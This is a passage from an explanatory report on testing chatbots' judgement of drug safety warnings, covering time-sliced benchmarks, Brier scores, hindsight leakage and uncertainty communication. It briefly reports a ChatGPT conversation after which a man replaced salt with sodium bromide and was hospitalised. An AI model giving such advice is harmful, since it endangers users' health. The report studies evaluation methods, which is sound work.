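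Adding such warnings would not be enough if the test counted only correct answers. Suppose a test contains 100 warnings that contradict the official position, of which 5 later prove true. A model that rejects them all is right 95% of the time. A second model accepts 4 of the 5 true warnings but also 8 of the 95 false ones, so it is right 91% of the time. The first model ranks higher although it missed every true warning. The second does less harm if a missed warning is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, because it misses 4 fewer true warnings and raises 8 more false alarms.

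The answers that models are tested against can also be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, criticise tests that treat official drug labels as the truth about treatments. They use the published case of a 28-year-old woman who was admitted to hospital nine times in a year for pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Her doctors found a variant in a gene linked to cystic fibrosis and gave her ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and her pancreatitis resolved completely.

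Kaul and Khurshid turned her case into a multiple-choice question and ran it through the automatic checks that one such test used to confirm its answers. In those checks, Gemini compared each answer with the drug's label, which does not cover this use. Gemini approved "ineffective" as correct. A model that answered "effective, with low certainty" would have been marked wrong, even though that answer matched what happened to the patient.

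After Kaul and Khurshid attached the case report, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty". The "low certainty" is essential, because one recovery is weak evidence that a drug works. They then attached the same report to a description of an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, and Gemini correctly answered "ineffective". The problem had been the label more than Gemini's reasoning. Pharmacists also checked the test's questions and might have caught this one, but Kaul and Khurshid point out that a similar test had no such check.

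Nobody outside the AI companies can fill these gaps by studying real conversations. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could at least detect the bromide, but they were never able to see what ChatGPT had told him. If a chatbot instead wrongly tells someone that a drug cannot be causing their symptoms, the patient may never connect a late diagnosis with that conversation, and no regulator will receive a report of it.

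## Testing a model on the historical record and shaping its answers

Existing benchmarks rarely include warnings that officials first dismissed and later accepted, but researchers could build a time-sliced test from such warnings in the historical record. They would give a model only the evidence available at a past date, have it estimate how likely a warning is to be true, and score the estimate against what studies later established. To test the warning about rofecoxib as of December 2000, for example, they would give the model the results of the VIGOR trial and Merck's theory about naproxen, but nothing about the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug in 2004.

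### Choosing the cases and the evidence

Researchers should choose the warnings by a rule they fix in advance, because a list drawn from memory would contain too many scandals. They could, for example, take every potential safety signal that the FDA published in a given period, including those it closed without action.

Dated records of label changes show when each true warning became official. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, extracted side effects from current and past product information for medicines authorised across the EU. Their dataset holds 110,823 pairs of a medicine and a side effect, with the date each side effect entered the product information. A time-sliced test could use only the side effects that came to light after approval, about a quarter of the total. *PVLens* (2025) describes a tool that dates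 safety changes in American labels.

Such records list only the harms that regulators accepted, but a test also needs warnings that failed. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) tested a signal-detection method on 69 drugs that had all gained new safety information within two years of launch. That sample suits a test of how early a method detects real harms, but a chatbot that expected trouble from every new drug would score too well on it. Adding the 71 signals in Insani and colleagues' study that European regulators closed without action would help balance the sample. Researchers should leave out warnings that nobody has properly investigated, since counting them as false would reward a dismissive model.

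The next step is to assemble what was public at each date. Kefala and colleagues point out that testing a method on evidence from after a regulator's decision shows only whether it can confirm a known link. For rofecoxib, a file dated December 2000 would have to omit the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper, as well as the FDA reviewers' files, which came out two months later.

Later knowledge can also leak into a test through details that look harmless. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models to predict which of 675 large cancer trials would be completed. The trial registry's enrolment figure, which looks like part of a trial's design, changes from the planned number to the number of patients who had joined if the trial stops early. Anyone who compared the two numbers could often tell which trials had stopped. Date-restricted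 searches can also leak later knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes one that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the question only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

Researchers then ask the model for a probability, preferably several times. When Fezzi repeated the same questions, most models' estimates typically varied by about 2 percentage points, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's jumped between 0 and 100 on about a fifth of the trials.

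### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a warning, and let *y* be 1 if the warning proved true and 0 if it proved false. For *N* warnings,

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table gives invented estimates from two models for four warnings.

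| Warning | Outcome | Model A | Squared gap | Model B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide and birth defects | True | 90% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Rofecoxib and heart attacks | True | 90% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.49 |
| Bendectin and birth defects | False | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
| MMR and autism | False | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.13 | | 0.13 |

The two models have the same score, although Model A raised a false alarm about Bendectin and Model B missed the warning about rofecoxib. The difference shows when true and false warnings are averaged separately. Model A scores 0.01 on the true warnings and 0.25 on the false ones, and Model B scores the reverse. A person with angina who was taking rofecoxib would have been better off with Model A, and a pregnant woman with severe nausea with Model B. Researchers should therefore report both averages and let readers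 weigh them by the harms that set the threshold for each response.

Separate averages for true and false warnings matter even more when true warnings are rare. If 5 of 100 warnings are true, a model that gives every warning a 5% chance of being true gets an excellent overall Brier score of 0.0475. But its average on the five true warnings is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Fezzi's results include an example of this problem. In one version of the test, 94% of the trials had run to completion. A constant forecast, which gave every trial the completion rate of earlier trials, scored 0.057. All four models did worse, scoring from 0.089 to 0.201, even though they ranked the trials well. Their AUC, the chance that a model gives a completed trial a higher probability than a stopped one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, while guessing would give 0.5. After a statistical correction to their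 probabilities, all four beat the constant forecast. A chatbot might likewise tell a strong drug warning from a weak one and still give misleading percentages for both.

### Models that already know the ending

Today's chatbots are trained on text written long after 2004, including accounts of how the rofecoxib dispute ended. Hindsight leakage occurs when this information improves an estimate that should rest only on earlier evidence.

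Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions on subjects such as politics and business. The answers to some questions were known before any of the models finished training, and the answers to others only afterwards. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups. Human forecasters had found the groups about equally hard (Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243), so difficulty probably doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

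The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because news outlets cover elections and wars so heavily. They also covered rofecoxib heavily, so the instruction would probably work poorly there too. Reading a model's explanations does not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues checked explanations given under this instruction and found that more than 98% contained no explicit reference to later events, yet the models still did better on the older questions.

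A little leakage can distort a score a great deal. Suppose that without leakage, a model's estimate for rofecoxib in December 2000 is 50%, which has a squared gap of 0.25 from the truth. If a vague memory of the scandal moves the estimate halfway to the truth, to 75%, the squared gap falls by three quarters, to 0.0625. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive the general rule in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*: if leakage moves an estimate a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, the squared gap shrinks to (1 − *w*)² of its size without leakage.

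Zhang and Stadie also criticise the usual check for leakage, which compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. They tested five leading models only on questions that nobody could have answered until after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, which the check would wrongly treat as a sign of leakage. A model can do better on older questions without leakage because it knows more about events close to its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* found that accuracy also declined gradually for newer medical guidelines, with no sharp drop at the cutoff.

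Their objection also weakens one of Li and colleagues' arguments. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek may have memorized the answers, but its advantage may also have come from more recent background knowledge. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff or comparing the model with a similar one whose training data cannot contain the answers. No current chatbot has a cutoff before 2004, so researchers can't use either method for rofecoxib.

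### Dated models, disguised names and live signals

The most direct remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with cutoffs for each year from 2013 to 2024. Researchers could ask the 2020 version whether COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, a question doctors had not yet raised. But even the oldest version's training data could include reports of rofecoxib's withdrawal. The models are also tiny by current standards, at 1.3 billion parameters each, so their answers are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would judge the same questions. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which presents similar chat models, describes the results as a conservative lower bound on forecasting accuracy.

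An easier remedy is to disguise the drug. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) describes a procedure for company news that replaces the identifying details, asks a model to guess the company, and paraphrases the text if the model guesses correctly, for up to three rounds. It also removes every date, number and percentage. That wouldn't work for a drug warning, because a reader can't judge the VIGOR trial without knowing that there were 20 heart attacks in one group and 4 in the other.

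Leaving the numbers in makes the case easier to recognise. Fezzi removed the title, registry number and enrolment from each cancer trial, and the models still supplied the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of them. A model would surely recognise a painkiller that spares the stomach but whose users have five times as many heart attacks as people taking naproxen. Disguising a case can also change how well a model reasons. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which replacing names turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one. It also gives a medical question that the model answered correctly only after the names were replaced.

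*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking the date of each claim in a model's reasoning and keeping only those that pass. This should catch a model that cites the 2004 trial, but it may miss one that rates rofecoxib as riskier because it was trained on the trial's results, without citing them.

Testing a model on signals that are still under review avoids the problem. Researchers can record the model's estimate for such a signal, like the one about immunoglobulin medicines that European regulators took up in October 2026, and wait for the result. The wait can be long. The FDA took 27 months to require a warning about semaglutide and NAION. Developers may replace the model before enough signals are resolved to judge it.

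Testing a model on recent outcomes reduces the chance that it has already seen them, but leaves few cases. Fezzi found 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's training cutoff of 1 December 2025. GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.84 on the main set to 0.65 on these trials, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Part of the drop may be because the later trials were harder to predict, as many stopped for business reasons. Claude could also have seen some of the results, because its training data run to June 2026. On the 43 trials that finished or stopped after June 2026, Claude's AUC was 0.82, but only nine of them had stopped early and the interval ran from 0.69 to 0.94. A test of drug warnings would need far more than nine that proved correct.

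Old cases are still useful for finding bad habits. A model that dismisses VIGOR even though its training data covers the withdrawal has probably learned to favor official positions too readily. A good score on the same case is much weaker evidence of sound judgment, because the model could have drawn the answer from that data.

### Can models predict safety decisions or reversals?

No published test appears to have measured whether a chatbot can predict which safety signals regulators will act on. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviews 83 studies of language models as support tools for detecting, sorting and documenting drug reactions. These tasks are useful, but a model can do them well without being able to identify which new warnings are true.

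Two studies come closer. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (2025) used trial registrations to predict whether patients on the experimental treatment would have serious adverse events more often than those in the comparison group. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.78. Some of those comparisons are probably easy to predict, such as a toxic cancer drug against a placebo, and the model did not predict which harms would occur.

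*Capturing Unanticipated Drug Toxicities Using an Ensemble Machine Learning Approach* trained programs to tell withdrawn drugs from others. The best single program, which used the proteins each drug inhibits, was right 84.3% of the time. That accuracy would be much less useful in practice, because withdrawals are rare. Only 3 of the 222 drugs Downing and colleagues followed left the market for safety reasons. If the program were equally accurate for both kinds of drug, it would catch two or three of those and wrongly flag about 34 of the others.

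Research on scientific forecasting suggests that models are better at identifying how something might happen than at predicting whether it will. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from a list of options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. None of the six models was right more than 53% of the time when asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. A model with this weakness might explain how a drug could harm the heart but judge poorly whether it does.

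In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models which drug targets would enter a first clinical trial for a disease in the following year. The models did about as well as a simple count of each target's past trials, and giving them evidence dated before the decision helped little. Five of the six did clearly better when given the newest evidence, but that evidence usually included the trial itself.

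Results from economics are more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked models to predict the results of 39 papers from plans registered in advance, and found the forecasts generally very accurate. But the models were predicting effect sizes in planned experiments. A new drug warning often has no such experiment behind it and may rest on a few reports and one flawed study.

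Models can also go wrong after medicine has reversed itself. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested 12 models on real medical reversals and found that an outdated document could make a model give a wrong answer to a question it got right without the document. Zeng and colleagues found that models kept outdated content in 10.7% of answers when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of its advice, compared with 3.0% when it had only added something. A new safety warning often changes how confident doctors should be, so a chatbot should check the date of each document it finds and tell the user how recent its evidence is.

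### How readers respond to uncertainty

A well-calibrated estimate helps only if people trust it enough to use it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 1,122 people a short text about unemployment, tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower".

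The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and trust in the report's writers by 0.28. The range lowered trust in the number by only 0.17, which was not statistically significant, and left trust in the writers almost unchanged. A second experiment confirmed the result for trust in the number, but in that experiment the sentence did not reduce trust in the writers. The comparison also somewhat favours numbers, because only the range showed readers how large the uncertainty was.

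Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. A chatbot therefore loses little trust by saying "between 15% and 50%", and the user learns more than from "there may be a risk".

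Statements of consensus reliably change what people think scientists believe. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, people who read that agreement on climate change was high raised their estimate of it from about 79% to 92%, while those who read that agreement was relatively low cut their estimate to 67%. A false impression of division can therefore distort people's estimates about as much as an accurate statement improves them, which is a strong argument against false balance.

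The effect on people's own views is weaker. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found small shifts in belief and no direct effect on support for public action. For vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that consensus messages raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, but found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. A model should still tell a parent that researchers overwhelmingly reject a link between MMR and autism, because it is true, but saying so may not be enough to persuade anyone. When a signal is new, there is usually no consensus to report.

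Two-sided answers can gain or lose trust depending on how they present the two sides. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, defend giving people the evidence openly. But the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which readers trusted a source less when half the experts said aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Other studies in the review had mixed results, so this finding is a reason for care rather than a firm rule. When researchers do agree that a question is open, a model can say so and then give the evidence for and against.

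Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, advise health officials to identify the type of uncertainty and to emphasise its positive side where possible, for example when it reflects a growing body of evidence. A model should be wary of the second suggestion, since a patient might take a cheerful tone as reassurance about the drug. Gretton and Mastroianni also warn that long-term effects may differ from short-term effects. Most of these experiments measured people's reactions immediately after they read a short text, but a patient may use a chatbot for years.

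### An example of an answer

Suppose someone takes Mirvotan, an invented blood pressure tablet, and has read that it can make people go deaf. They ask whether this is true and whether they should stop. A model could answer like this:

> *The drug, the studies and the figures in this illustration are invented.* Mirvotan might cause sudden hearing loss, usually in one ear. Nobody has shown that it does, but there is enough evidence to take the question seriously, and the regulator began a review last month. The main evidence comes from the medical records of 200,000 people. Over a year, 30 of the 100,000 people on Mirvotan suddenly lost hearing, compared with 15 of the 100,000 on another blood pressure drug. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and chance could explain some of the gap. A second study found no clear difference, and nobody knows how the drug would damage hearing. I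 think there's about a 30% chance that Mirvotan causes some cases, though anything from 15% to 50% would be reasonable. If it does, and the first study's figures are right, that's about one extra case a year for every 6,700 people who take it. A larger study that confirms each case with a hearing test would do the most to settle this. It's safer not to stop taking Mirvotan on your own, because your blood pressure could rise and make a stroke more likely. You can ask your doctor or pharmacist about alternatives, especially if you already have poor hearing in one ear. If your hearing suddenly gets worse, you need medical help the same day, because early treatment may save it. If you think the drug has affected your hearing, you can report it even if you aren't sure, through the FDA's MedWatch in the US, the Yellow Card scheme in the UK, or your national medicines regulator elsewhere.

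The 30% comes from Bayes' rule with rough inputs. A warning that specialists take seriously might start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the first study's result is four times as likely when the drug causes hearing loss as when it doesn't, the odds rise to 1 to 1. If the second study's result is only 0.4 times as likely, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. Another careful reader could choose different ratios, so the answer gives a wide range.

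If the user mentioned that the hearing in one ear had dropped that morning, the answer should start with the advice to get medical help the same day, and could discuss the studies later.

Because the answer includes a probability, researchers can save it with its date and score it later. If Mirvotan turns out to cause hearing loss, the squared difference between the model's probability of 0.3 and the outcome is 0.49, and if it doesn't, the squared difference is 0.09. Scoring several hundred such answers about real drugs would show whether the model tends to dismiss true warnings or believe false ones.
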